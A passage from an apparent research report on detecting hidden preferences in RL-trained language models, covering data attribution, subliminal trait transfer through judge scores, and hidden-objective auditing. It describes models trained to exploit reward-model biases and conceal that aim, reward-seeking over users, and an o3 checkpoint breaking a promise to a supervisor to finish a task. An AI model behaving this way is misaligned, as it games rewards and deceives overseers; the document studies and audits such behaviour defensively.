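Multiplying a simple text match by the advantage nearly reproduced Nautiyal's list of bonus rollouts. For a preference that shows in a name, an attribution method that can't beat this isn't worth using. The top-ranked items are also worth reading. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small language models with and without the sentences that showed a particular grammatical pattern or fact. The items that influence methods ranked highest were relevant on average but didn't always contain the pattern or fact.

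Nautiyal's negative result also has limits. It comes from one small model and one planted token, and the rollout test used newly generated answers from a single point in training. Nautiyal ran the rollout test with the fluency controls on only one method, cosine similarity, and did not test RL-IF, the method from Liu and colleagues. The link between gradient size and the bonus depends on dividing by the standard deviation, which some developers no longer do.

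Better test material is now available in *TDA-RL organisms*, a public release of 2-billion-parameter models trained with GRPO to comply with requests that appear to be tests and refuse others. The release includes the complete training record, and rerunning it reproduces the trained parameters exactly. Researchers can therefore delete rollouts from the record, rerun the training, and measure the result. However, replaying a fixed record doesn't capture how the altered policy would have changed the data it generated later in training.

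### A cause that attribution did find

Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri had more success with a behavior that nobody planted. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes their work on OLMo 2 7B, an openly documented model. Its developers used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Afterward, the model complied with some harmful requests it had previously refused, if they included a formatting instruction such as a word limit.

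Their method compares the model's internal activity on different answers. If $h(y)$ is the average activity while the model processes answer $y$, they compute

$$v_{\text{behavior}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left[h(y_k^{\text{after}}) - h(y_k^{\text{before}})\right], \qquad v_{\text{pair}} = h(y^{\text{better}}) - h(y^{\text{worse}})$$

The first vector, called the probe, is the difference between the answers after DPO and those before it, averaged over 150 prompts. The second describes what a training pair rewards. A pair gets a high score if the two vectors point in similar directions.

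Removing the 30,000 pairs that the probe scored highest, out of 378,000, and retraining cut the harmful behavior by 63 percent. Removing the same number of pairs chosen by a gradient-based method or a language-model judge cut it less, although both did better than the probe at the smallest number tested. Scoring with the probe cost about $30, compared with $320 for gradients and $500 for the judge. According to *Concept Influence* (2026), such a cheap method can work because probe scores are a first-order approximation of influence on a concept.

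The top pairs were easy to recognize because the better answer typically complied with a harmful request and the worse one refused. Twenty language models had written the answers, and dropping every pair that included an answer from any of four of them cut the behavior by 84 percent. This cause was therefore fairly concentrated in one kind of pair and in answers from a few models.

An investigator could try the same thing with rollouts by comparing activity on high-reward and low-reward answers to one prompt. Nautiyal says that Xiao and Aranguri did not test reinforcement learning from human feedback.

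### Causes spread across the data

The same kind of probe failed on sycophancy. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how often OLMo-3-7B abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. DPO raised the rate from 12 to 32 percent. Removing the 60,000 pairs with the highest probe scores, out of about 260,000, did not lower the rate.

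Reading the data would also have been misleading. Only 11 conversations involved a user correcting a fact, and the assistant didn't wrongly give way in any of them. When just one of two answers endorsed a user's false claim, that answer was labeled as preferred only 10.6 percent of the time.

Blank and colleagues traced the sycophancy to the models that wrote the answers. In half of the pairs, a large Qwen model wrote the better answer and a small one wrote the worse answer. The large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic in their test. Training on this type of pair produced a sycophancy rate of 35 percent, and swapping the labels produced 0.6 percent. Each pair apparently carried a faint trace of the difference between the two models. About 75,000 randomly chosen pairs, less than 30 percent of the dataset, were enough to produce the full effect.

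With this much redundancy, removing any one pair changes almost nothing, so an accurate influence score for it would be close to zero. The useful finding is the choice of writers, which would not appear in any ranking of pairs. GRPO compares answers from a single policy, so this mechanism may not apply to it, but a grader that slightly favors firm X in every environment would create just as much redundancy.

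The cause of a behavior can also differ between models. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) found that pretraining and supervised training had largely established sycophancy in the models it tested, and that preference training often added little. When Blank and colleagues tested Tülu-3 8B, sycophancy fell slightly during DPO. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that the pressure toward agreement in three preference datasets varied with the subject and whether the user was right. An effect that looks spread across a whole dataset may therefore be stronger in some parts of it.

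The closest evidence on political favoritism comes from Rosser and Lee's *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They trained a version of OLMo-3 7B on about 25,000 supervised examples and studied seven behaviors, including a liberal lean and answers friendly to the Chinese Communist Party. For each behavior, they removed the 10 or 25 percent of examples that attribution methods ranked highest, then retrained. For every behavior except refusal, this filtering generally worked no better than removing examples at random. Training on coding problems alone also brought out the political leanings. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model already had these traits as part of an assistant character learned earlier, and that almost any assistant-like data would bring them out.

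Their methods did work when the cause was concentrated. Training on a mix of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 ordinary chats made the model give harmful answers to unrelated questions 18.7 percent of the time, a side effect of narrow training called emergent misalignment. Removing the 6,000 examples that a language-model judge ranked highest cut the rate to zero. Ranking with a probe cut it to 2.7 percent, but ranking with EK-FAC, an influence method based on gradients, cut it only to 12.2 percent, compared with 13.9 percent for random removal. Episode scores also rely on gradients, so they may miss even causes that should be easy to find.

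### Removing data and replacing it

Data may contribute to a behavior even if removing it changes little. In Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, researchers trained a Gemini model on 10,000 prompts with answers written by a larger Gemini model. The trained model's outputs often expressed doubt that the year was 2026. Dropping the 734 prompts whose answers mentioned a date had almost no effect on this behavior, but keeping those prompts and substituting answers from other models removed it. The remaining Gemini answers seem to have been enough to teach the behavior when the date prompts were missing. The equivalent test for a biased grader would be to keep the suspect rollouts and correct their rewards.

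A close match between data and behavior also doesn't show that the data taught the behavior. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) identified internal features that cause emergent misalignment and searched a million web documents for text that activated them. They found many stories about villains and domination. Training on cleaned-up versions of these documents produced misaligned answers at most 4.6 percent of the time, and the model with that rate was often incoherent. Training on newly written prompts and answers based on the same documents raised the rate to 10.4 percent with little incoherence. When the prompts and answers were based on random documents instead, the rate was 4.0 percent. Both the subject matter and the form of the training data therefore contributed. Similarly, rollouts that discuss firm X at length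 could closely match the favoritism without having done much to teach it.

### Which causes suit episode scoring

Episode scores are most likely to reveal a planted cause when a small set of rollouts produced most of the bias. This could happen if a faulty version of the grader ran for 50 steps, or if a saboteur limited the bonus to prompts with a certain phrase. If the grader instead favored firm X throughout the run, and 20,000 groups each contributed a similar amount to the bias, the average group would account for 0.005 percent of the total. The ranking would then be mostly noise, and deleting the top 1 percent would leave nearly all of the bias.

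Adding up the scores for each environment might still help find a cause spread across many episodes. If the errors in individual scores are independent, summing over 1,000 rollouts improves the signal-to-noise ratio about 32-fold. But the errors from gradient size and fluency are systematic, so they would not cancel, and the investigator would have to remove them first.

Most of the useful comparisons happen while the behavior is still uncommon. When 92 percent of answers contain QZXBT, roughly 72 percent of groups of four will have it in every answer, assuming the answers are independent, and the bonus can't strengthen the habit in those groups. Using an earlier checkpoint, from when the behavior was uncommon, also reduces the fluency problem. If the cause continues throughout training, we can't tell from a high score whether a later rollout mostly contributed to the preference or mostly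 resulted from it.

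## When the graded text never mentions the favored party

Uplift and entity swaps both rely on text that names firm X. If the policy wrote only lists of numbers, and a grader that favored firm X scored them, there would be no name to count or swap, but the policy might still come to favor the firm. Researchers have produced a weak version of this effect in small models, using animals instead of firms.

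### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait from one model to another through training data that has no visible connection to the trait. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the standard experiment, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2025. Researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, for example by instructing it in a system prompt to love cats. The teacher then answers unrelated requests, such as one to continue a sequence of numbers. A "student" model trains on those answers and picks up the preference for cats.

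The effect is strongest when the teacher and student are copies of the same model. The original explanation, as summarized in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026), is that if both models start from the same parameters, a small training step on any of the teacher's output moves the student toward the teacher, or at least not away from it. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found the effect weak or absent when the teacher and student had different base models. More recent work has found transfer between different models when the requests cover a wide range of subjects.

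The effect can also be fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) found that the student's new preference weakened or disappeared when the test used a different system prompt from the one used in training.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026) warn in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that standard auditing of the training data would not catch the hidden signal. In these experiments, though, the teacher writes the text the student learns from. A grader passes on only a score, which leaves much less room to transmit a hidden trait.

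### A judge that ranks number sequences

Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested whether a judge's rankings are enough. They used two copies of Qwen 2.5 7B. The student had no special instructions and wrote five continuations of each number sequence. The judge's system prompt told it that it loved cats, lions or pandas. Its score for continuation $c$ was

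$$\Delta s(c) = \log p_{\text{judge}}(c \mid \text{loves cats}) - \log p_{\text{judge}}(c \mid \text{neutral prompt})$$

This score measures how much more likely the judge model would be to write the numbers itself when told to love cats, and is not a rating of their quality.

For each prompt, the highest-scoring continuation became the preferred answer and the lowest-scoring one the rejected answer. Magistrali and colleagues trained one student on these pairs with DPO and a second on the same pairs with the labels swapped. They then asked each student to choose a favorite from five animals, using 50 versions of the question. The table compares both students with a control trained on a neutral judge's rankings. The paper gives no unit for the shifts, so they are mainly useful for comparing with each other.

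| Judge's animal | Shift with the judge's labels | Shift with swapped labels | Difference | Questions on which the first student favored the animal more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.47 | −7.87 | 13.34 | 82% |
| Lion | +9.51 | −3.73 | 13.24 | 96% |
| Panda | +0.29 | −1.07 | 1.36 | 52% |

The rankings clearly shifted the preference for cats and lions but hardly changed it for pandas. Magistrali and colleagues suspect that the judge's original preference for each animal matters. They also repeated the process, with the trained students writing new sequences for the judge to rank. With DPO, all three differences shrank in the second round. When the students instead trained only on the preferred sequences, the differences grew, but from much smaller starting values. For lions, the difference rose from 2.26 to 3.72.

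The scoring method is the main reason for caution. Subtracting the neutral score removes nearly everything except the effect of loving cats, and a developer would have no reason to grade answers this way. Magistrali and colleagues also tried a more ordinary judge, which read two sequences and chose one. When the judge's preference came only from its system prompt, the student trained on its labels favored the animal more than the swapped student did on just 0 percent of questions for cats, 12 percent for lions and 34 percent for pandas, so the preference moved, if anything, in the wrong direction. When the researchers also trained the judge to love the animal, the figures rose to 84 percent for lions and 62 percent for pandas, but the figure for cats was only 2 percent.

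### A test with GRPO

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) removed the subtraction and used GRPO. The students, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, wrote lists of either invented words or numbers such as 3.47. The judge was a copy of the student's starting model that either had a system prompt saying it loved an animal or was fine-tuned to prefer that animal. The reward was the log-probability that the judge gave to the list. Lists that broke the format or contained the animals' names got the lowest reward in their group.

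Each run lasted 80 steps, with 32 groups of eight lists per step. Kim and Choi paired it with a second run that had the same starting weights and prompts but a judge that loved a different animal. For a pair such as sloths and lemurs, they measured the student's preference as

$$B = \frac{1}{40}\sum_{j=1}^{40}\left[\log \pi(\text{sloth} \mid j) - \log \pi(\text{lemur} \mid j)\right], \qquad S = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta B_{\text{sloth judge}} - \Delta B_{\text{lemur judge}}\right)$$

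The sum covers 40 questions, each with a partly written answer that stops just before the animal's name. $\Delta B$ is the change in $B$ over training. A positive $S$ means each student ended up closer to its judge's animal than it would have with the other judge.

The pairing is necessary because GRPO moves $B$ for reasons unrelated to the judge's animal. In one condition with Llama and number lists, $B$ fell by 0.59 under the sloth-loving judge and by 0.77 under the lemur-loving one, so both students moved toward lemurs. Someone who compared only the first student before and after training would have concluded that its judge favored lemurs, but $S$ was +0.089, in favor of the judge's animal.

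Kim and Choi tested 48 conditions, combining two students, two ways of giving the judge its preference, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals. They excluded two conditions because the starting model broke the format too often. In 17 of the other 46, they found a transfer at a 5 percent false-discovery rate, meaning that about 5 percent of such findings should be false on average. An eighteenth condition narrowly missed this threshold but met their slightly looser criterion. In all 18, the student moved in the judge's direction. Six of the 18 used number lists, in which no animal's name could appear.

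Some of these 18 results are more secure than others. Ten remain after a stricter correction that allows for any dependence between conditions. In one of the 18, the invented words revealed the animal early on. One judge loved slugs, and 13 to 18 percent of the lists at that stage contained words such as "squishy" and "slithery". The 28 conditions without an established transfer may still have an effect too small to detect.

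### How rankings of unrelated text move a preference

Kim and Choi's explanation starts from the influence score described earlier. One update changes $B$ by about $\eta \sum_c A(c)\,k(c)$, where $A(c)$ is the advantage of list $c$ and $k(c)$ is the inner product that measures how much making the list more likely would raise $B$. At the first step, the two students in a pair are identical, so $k$ is the same for both and only the advantages differ. The expected change in $S$ is then

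$$\Delta S \approx \eta \sum_c d(c)\,k(c), \qquad d(c) = \frac{A_1(c) - A_2(c)}{2}$$

where $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the advantages under the two judges. Because $d$ averages zero within each group, this sum is proportional to the covariance between $d$ and $k$. The preference moves toward the first judge's animal if that judge gives relatively higher scores to lists that happen to raise $B$.

In a hypothetical example, an elephant-loving judge and a tiger-loving judge score the same four lists of numbers. Their scores differ only on lists 2 and 3, and only by 0.4.

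| List | Elephant judge's score | Tiger judge's score | $A_1$ | $A_2$ | $d$ | $k$ | $d \times k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −30.0 | −30.0 | +1.411 | +1.411 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | −33.2 | −32.8 | −0.094 | +0.094 | −0.094 | −1 | +0.094 |
| 3 | −32.8 | −33.2 | +0.094 | −0.094 | +0.094 | +1 | +0.094 |
| 4 | −36.0 | −36.0 | −1.411 | −1.411 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The last column sums to +0.188, so the update favors elephants relative to the one the other judge would have produced. Both judges still push the student toward tigers overall, with $\sum A k$ equal to −1.22 for the elephant judge and −1.60 for the tiger judge. Most of that push comes from list 1, which both judges rate equally highly.

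The real signal was just as small a part of the two judges' effect, 96 to 99.6 percent of which was common to both. The signal could still affect training because GRPO compares lists within a group, where swapping two nearly tied lists is enough to change the update. In two conditions, Kim and Choi replaced the eight scores in each group with fixed values that kept only their order, and the transfer was about as large as before.

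### Four stages between judge and student

Kim and Choi divide the process into emission, absorption, transfer and behavior. It can break down at any of these stages.

Emission means the judge's preference shows in its scores. To measure it, Kim and Choi made eight versions of each judge, with different wordings or random seeds, and checked whether judges favoring different animals disagreed more than judges favoring the same animal. They did in 45 of the 46 conditions, by about 40 percent for invented words and 10 percent for numbers. With invented words, judges preferred strings that shared letters with their animal's name. With numbers, judges slightly favored larger or smaller numbers depending on their animal, but the direction was unrelated to the animal's real size.

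Much of this came from the animal's name appearing in the judge's prompt rather than from the judge's attitude toward it. Changing "You love" to "You hate" left most of the number preferences in place. In three of six conditions retrained this way, the student still moved toward the animal its judge was told to hate. So a grader's prompt that criticizes firm X, or only mentions it, could conceivably push a policy toward the firm, but no one has tested this with firms.

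Absorption is the correlation between $d$ and $k$, which shows whether the judge's preference falls on lists that would move this particular student. It ranged from about −0.47 to +0.42 across conditions. In the 35 conditions with enough data, absorption averaged over the eight versions of the judge correlated at 0.49 with the final transfer. The result can depend heavily on chance. Among judges that differed only in their fine-tuning seed, one with an absorption of +0.42 produced an $S$ of +0.092 for elephants over tigers, while another with −0.41 produced −0.093, meaning its student moved away from the animal the judge preferred.

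These pushes accumulate over training to produce transfer. Transfer is hard to predict because $k$ changes as the student does. Kim and Choi applied the starting model's $k$ to the logged lists of 102 pairs of runs, and the result matched the sign of the final $S$ in only 55, about the rate expected by chance. Recomputing the gradient of $B$ at saved checkpoints and combining it with the actual change in the weights gave the right sign in 59 of 60 intervals. Removing only the difference between the two judges' scores eliminated the transfer, which is the best evidence that this difference caused it.

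Results also varied a lot between random seeds, which accounted for 96 to 98 percent of the variation in $S$ among runs with the same animals. Kim and Choi say that one pair of runs gives almost no information about a condition. This is a problem for a developer with only one run to examine.

The last stage, behavior, asks whether the shift in $B$ changes what the student actually answers, and here the evidence is weakest.

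### How small the effect is

Across the 18 established conditions, $S$ averaged 0.035. At that average, the ratio of the two names' probabilities differs between the paired students by a factor of $e^{0.07} \approx 1.07$. If one student gave the two animals equal probability, the other would give its judge's animal about 51.7 percent of their combined probability. For comparison, when Draganov and colleagues openly rewarded praise of a target, their model chose the target about twice as often.

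Kim and Choi sampled answers in 12 conditions and found a change in two, of about 0.5 and 0.9 percentage points. Neither change is significant after correcting for the 12 tests, and one occurred in a condition where they had not established a transfer in $B$. Larger shifts in $B$ didn't reliably change the answers. The shift for sloths and lemurs, in the condition described earlier, was more than twice as large as the shift for warblers and slugs, but answers changed only for warblers and slugs. The shift for warblers had extended to the capitalized singular, "Warbler", which is how a direct answer begins, while the shift for sloths had not extended to that form of the name.

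Further experiments tested traits that matter more for safety, using judges that loved being rude, harsh or persuasive, each paired with a judge that loved the opposite or a neutral manner. The students still wrote only invented words or numbers. By the end of training, transfer was established in six of the 12 conditions, toward the judge's trait in four and away from it in two. The largest transfer was for harshness in Qwen, where the average shift was nearly as large as the standard deviation between pairs of runs. Measured by the probabilities of prepared answers, the student's choices moved toward the judge's trait in three conditions, by at most one percentage point.

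### When the judge is a different model

Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with each student's judge built from the other student's model. No condition reached their criterion. On the same seeds, the average transfer fell from 0.016 to 0.002, and the interval around 0.002 includes zero. They also replaced the judge in eight conditions where the transfer had worked, using an 8-billion-parameter model from each of the two families. None of the 16 combinations produced an established transfer, even when the larger judge came from the student's own family.

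The new judges' preferences still showed in their scores, but on different lists. Their score differences correlated at most 0.12 with those of the student's own judge. Of the four stages, emission still occurred, but absorption mostly did not. The judges' scores still overlapped slightly for invented words, because every judge favored the letters of its animal's name.

This is good news for developers whose grader comes from another model family, but it is unclear how widely it applies. Madl trained students to match a teacher's probabilities for every token except the one the teacher had learned to overuse. The students started overusing that token too, even when they came from an independently trained model with the same vocabulary. But they learned from thousands of probabilities at each position, including those of closely related words, whereas a grader returns one number for a whole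 answer. A grader's favoritism would therefore be harder to transfer to an unrelated model.

### What can be compared when the text is uninformative

A person or monitor reading the number lists in these experiments would find nothing to report, however many they read, because a list that teaches a student to prefer elephants looks like any other. The searches described earlier might show that the numbers had grown larger or smaller, but not which animal preference caused the change.

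Episode scores can measure influence on a chosen preference even when the text never names it, but here they don't identify which episodes carried the judge's bias. In the four-list example, list 4 has the highest influence score for elephants under the elephant judge (+1.41). Both judges graded that list identically, so the elephant judge's preference doesn't explain its high influence score. Lists 2 and 3, which carried the bias, had influence scores of only 0.09 each.

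A second grader reveals more. The example's bias is visible only in the difference between two judges' advantages, and an investigator could look for a similar difference in a real log:

1. Rescore a large sample of rollouts with the suspect grader and with a reference grader, which should be the same model without the suspect prompt or fine-tuning.
2. Compute the advantages under each and subtract them.
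3. Tell copies of the reference model that they love firm X or one of several rivals, and score the same rollouts with each copy.
4. Check whether the suspect grader's pattern of differences resembles the firm-X pattern more than the rivals' patterns.

No one has tested this procedure on an unknown preference. Kim and Choi's results suggest it could work for a preference in a prompt, because eight wordings of the same preference produced patterns that agreed closely with their average (about 0.94, where 1 would be identical). For judges that acquired their preference through fine-tuning, the figure was 0.60, so a match would be harder to find. The investigator would also need to remove what all the patterns have in common, since most of a prompt's effect on the scores was the same whichever animal it named. Because love and hate produce similar patterns, a match might identify the firm without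 showing whether the grader favored or opposed it.

Kim and Choi suggest a related check before training, in which a developer tells the judge to love each trait on a list, along with its opposite, and measures emission and absorption on the student's own answers. In the tests with rude, harsh and persuasive judges, the three conditions with the weakest absorption showed no transfer, and the other nine started moving in the predicted direction. But in the animal experiments, a rule based on absorption was only 57 percent accurate at predicting which conditions would have an established transfer, while always predicting none was 61 percent accurate. The check also tests for favoritism toward firm X only if someone thinks to put it on the list.

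Some methods can recover an unlisted trait in the original kind of subliminal learning. One, called SALVE, finds an artificial prompt that would make the teacher's model produce the dataset, then has the model put that prompt into words. Hadley and Gultepe found that the gradients of subliminal data correlate with the internal direction used to give the teacher its trait. These methods rely on text that a biased model wrote, so with a biased grader they would have to use the scores as well.

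### Auditing the finished model

A model may show a preference that has no trace in its training text. In one of Madl's experiments, the hidden token was a brand name. Training never used the student's probability for that name, yet it rose to 0.40 on average across ten brands, about 2,500 times its starting value. The teacher had also raised the probabilities of related tokens. Models represent such tokens in similar ways, so training the student on them raised the brand name's probability too. Filtering a firm's name out of the training targets may therefore not remove the preference.

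Madl audited the finished student by looking for the token whose probability had risen most abnormally compared with students trained without the trait. In the main tests, which covered two models and used both ordinary and rare words, the hidden token was among the top five in all 32 students. The audit didn't require the teacher or a list of suspected tokens. It would suit a model that has learned to name a firm too often, if the firm's name is a single token. When a name had several tokens, only the first transferred.

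The audit failed for behavior that depends on the situation. Madl trained teachers to agree with users' false claims and then hid words of agreement and correction from the students' training. The students still acquired about 63 percent of the teacher's sycophancy, and none of the four kinds of audit Madl tried could trace it to a token or find one to remove. The training prompts did contain users' claims, so the data wasn't wholly unrelated to sycophancy. A model that softens its criticism of firm X only when asked about a scandal might be just as hard to catch.

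Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) worked from the weights instead in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*. Their "weight lens" identified nearly every student's trait from a single trained model, including traits that didn't show in the images generated with that model. The students had learned from a teacher's number sequences, so it is unclear whether a judge's scores would leave an equally readable trace.

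The small size of the effect is another obstacle. Madl's audit worked on increases as small as fivefold, but the typical effect in Kim and Choi's experiments was a factor of 1.07. Ordinary training changed the same preferences by more than that.

### From small models to deployed ones

No one has shown this kind of transfer through rewards in a model as large as the ones companies deploy. Each of Kim and Choi's runs used about 20,000 short lists, compared with the 9.2 million answers in one pass through the *DeepSeekMath* questions. A longer run would give the bias more chances to accumulate, but the bias might not keep growing. When Kim and Choi extended one condition to 160 steps at a constant learning rate, $S$ peaked at 0.100 near step 48 and then fell to 0.018.

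Both studies also graded text in an unusual way, by how likely the judge model would be to write it. Judges usually read an answer and write down a mark or a choice. The only test of a judge that wrote down its choice gave inconsistent results. Rounding marks to whole numbers might erase many of the tiny differences that carried the preference, although a tiny difference can still change a mark when two answers are close. Real answers also differ in quality far more than lists of random numbers do.

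In every case, researchers had planted the preference. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that biases that arise naturally may transfer differently. The experiments with judges used animals and speaking styles, so it is unknown whether a judge's preference for a company or government would transfer through unrelated text, or would be strong enough to change a recommendation.

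For now, rescoring the log with a reference grader is worth doing only if the simpler tests of the original grader find no favoritism and that grader is a copy of the policy's starting model. In future runs, using a grader from another model family would reduce the risk of hidden transfer, though it would need its own swap tests.

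## When the model infers whom it is meant to favor

A model could come to favor firm X even if every grader treats the firm fairly. Suppose training teaches the model a general aim, such as giving graders whatever they like, and the model has come to believe from web pages that its maker's graders like praise of firm X. Together, these would lead it to praise the firm. Answers that praised firm X never earned extra reward, so the training log shows no uplift and a swap test on the grader finds no gap. Scoring individual episodes wouldn't help much either, because the rollouts that taught the general aim might be about Python or recipes, and the belief about firm X came from web pages.

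No one has demonstrated this with a company or a politician. The clearest demonstration involves chocolate, movie recommendations and other harmless quirks.

### An aim that went beyond its rewards

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it believed reward models score highly. They invented 52 biases for reward models to have. One was that reward models score recipes higher if they contain chocolate, even when it doesn't belong. Another was that they penalize advice to see a doctor. The training had three stages:

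1. The model trained on machine-written documents, such as memos and paper abstracts, that presented the 52 biases as real findings.
2. It trained on example answers that exploited 47 of the biases. The researchers removed any example in which one of the other five could have applied.
3. It went through reinforcement learning with a simulated reward model that had the 47 biases and was indifferent to the other five.

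The model also began exploiting the five held-out biases. Training on the documents alone left its behavior about the same, and it exploited these biases much less when the researchers skipped the documents and kept the other two stages. The documents supplied the beliefs about reward models, and the later training taught the model to act on them, so an investigator who examined only one of these datasets would miss part of the cause.

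The model also acted on biases that were absent from its training. Marks and colleagues gave it several news articles, one of which reported that reward models like blocks of computer code, and then asked about a different article. The trained model sometimes put a pointless code block in its answer. It did this more often than when the article attributed a bias to another group, such as mathematicians, so it wasn't just copying what it had read. The original model showed almost no such difference.

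These results come from a model that researchers had trained heavily toward this behavior, with dozens of rewarded biases that all fit one explanation. Real reward models have biases too, but a model would need to know about them to exploit them in this way.

### Four blind audits

Marks and colleagues also trained the model to conceal its aim and then gave it to four teams who knew nothing about it. The teams had to explain why the model ended poems with a stanza about the poem itself. This habit was one of the five held-out biases, so neither the supervised examples nor the reinforcement learning episodes included it.

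| Team | Access | Route to the answer | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | Found a sparse autoencoder feature for reward-model biases | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Collected odd behaviors, then found the same kind of feature | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Got the model to mention reward models, then searched the data | 10 |
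| 4 | Questions and answers only | Did not find it | More than 70 |

All three successful teams found the invented documents, about 450 of the 4.5 million texts in their sample of pretraining data, without reading the sample from the beginning. Team 1 fed the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviors and looked at which features became active. One feature responded to text about reward-model biases, and the examples that activated it included the invented documents.

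Team 3 had the model continue a fake private scratchpad hundreds of times and noticed that the model kept mentioning reward models and an Oxford study. Before the team could search for those terms, it found one of the documents by luck while searching for a fictional name from a reinforcement learning episode. The name appeared in both because the language model that generated the data tended to reuse names.

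Team 4 noticed strange behaviors but couldn't rule out that someone had trained each of them directly. Access to the training data might have settled this, since the examples demonstrated only some of the behaviors. Similarly, if a complete training record contains no reward for favoring firm X, it is more plausible that the model inferred the preference, although the firm's reputation in the pretraining data could also explain the favoritism.

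Marks and colleagues later compared search methods and found that combining keywords that describe a bias usually failed. Searching by meaning for a description such as "recommending popular movies" often worked, but an auditor would have to know roughly what to look for. Someone investigating firm X should therefore search for text about whom the model's maker or its graders prefer, as well as for examples of the favoritism.

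Tracing the favoritism may be harder outside the experiment, because the experiment's documents spelled out each bias. If a model picked up its maker's preferences from thousands of news stories, no single story would look like the source.

### Traces in the finished model

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B, using DPO on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers instead of reinforcement learning, and released the model. The new model also exploited held-out biases. A version trained only to imitate high-scoring answers generalized less well, which suggests that the comparison with low-scoring answers helped teach the general aim.

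Marks and colleagues obtained information about reward models from the original model in 11.4 percent of samples by having it complete a third-person description of the assistant's strange behavior. In the replication, the rate fell to nearly zero after the model was trained to resist questioning.

Sheshadri and colleagues found one sparse autoencoder feature that was active both when the model exploited many different biases and when it processed the invented documents. The feature links behaviors that look unrelated, such as quoting a country's population and recommending a movie. But it also responds to ordinary text about chemistry and technology, and they don't know whether an auditor would have recognized its importance.

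Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, looked for changes in token probabilities instead. For each token $v$ and each stretch of text $x$, they computed

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{after}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{before}}(x)$$

where $\ell$ is the logit, the raw score that a model converts into a probability. The method lists the tokens whose scores rose most at each position in a collection of ordinary text, then counts how often each token makes the list. The recommended settings use the top 100 tokens at 30 positions in each of 1,000 texts.

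On the replication model, the most frequent tokens matched at least a third of the 52 biases. Variants of "AI" were the four most frequent, "Kotlin" (a programming language) was fifth, and "chocolate" was eighth. Spanish or multilingual text produced color words, which matched a held-out bias toward such words in Spanish answers.

Kocher and colleagues had the list of biases when they made these matches. An auditor without it would have to guess what connected "chocolate" and "Kotlin". The documents also used these words often, so their higher scores may show only which topics the documents covered. A higher score also doesn't show that the model favors something. The Kotlin bias was about something reward models supposedly *penalize*, and the score for firm X's name could likewise rise in a model that had learned to avoid the firm. Still, the method needs only the model's token scores and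 a copy of the model from before the training, and it could give an investigator words to search for in the data.

### Whether ordinary training teaches such an aim

Marks and colleagues created the aim on purpose. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for it in checkpoints of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The checkpoints came from a reinforcement learning run that was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They define reward-seeking as how much a model's behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards.

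A model that tries to please its grader and one that tries to please its users behave identically as long as the two want the same thing. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained copies of each checkpoint on invented documents that gave the grader and another party opposite preferences. In one copy's documents, the grader liked list comprehensions and users liked for-loops, which are two ways to write the same Python code. The other copy's documents reversed the preferences. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the rates at which the two copies write list comprehensions, the measure is

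$$\Delta = \log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

A positive value means that the model sides with the grader.

The second party is necessary because a model may treat one party's preference as evidence of another's. In an early test, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from documents that European law required list comprehensions. It inferred that the leadership supported the law, and wrote list comprehensions. An experimenter who varied only the law would have thought the model was loyal to the European Union.

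To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified the party each version was trained to please. On three other kinds of task, the version trained to please users appeared to lean slightly toward the grader, perhaps because the original model already did. Of the three, the version trained to please the leadership comes closest to favoritism toward a named party, but it favored the leadership's taste in code.

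The o3 tests covered four checkpoints and three choices of coding style. On average across 14 evaluations, the models sided with the grader more as training went on, whether the grader conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. When the conflict didn't involve the grader, the results changed much less. The increase was clear on short Python tasks, but results on some of the other tasks were mixed.

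In another experiment, honesty conflicted with finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed for the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
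| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.21 |

The late checkpoint broke the promise about as often before it trained on any documents. The belief that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behavior.

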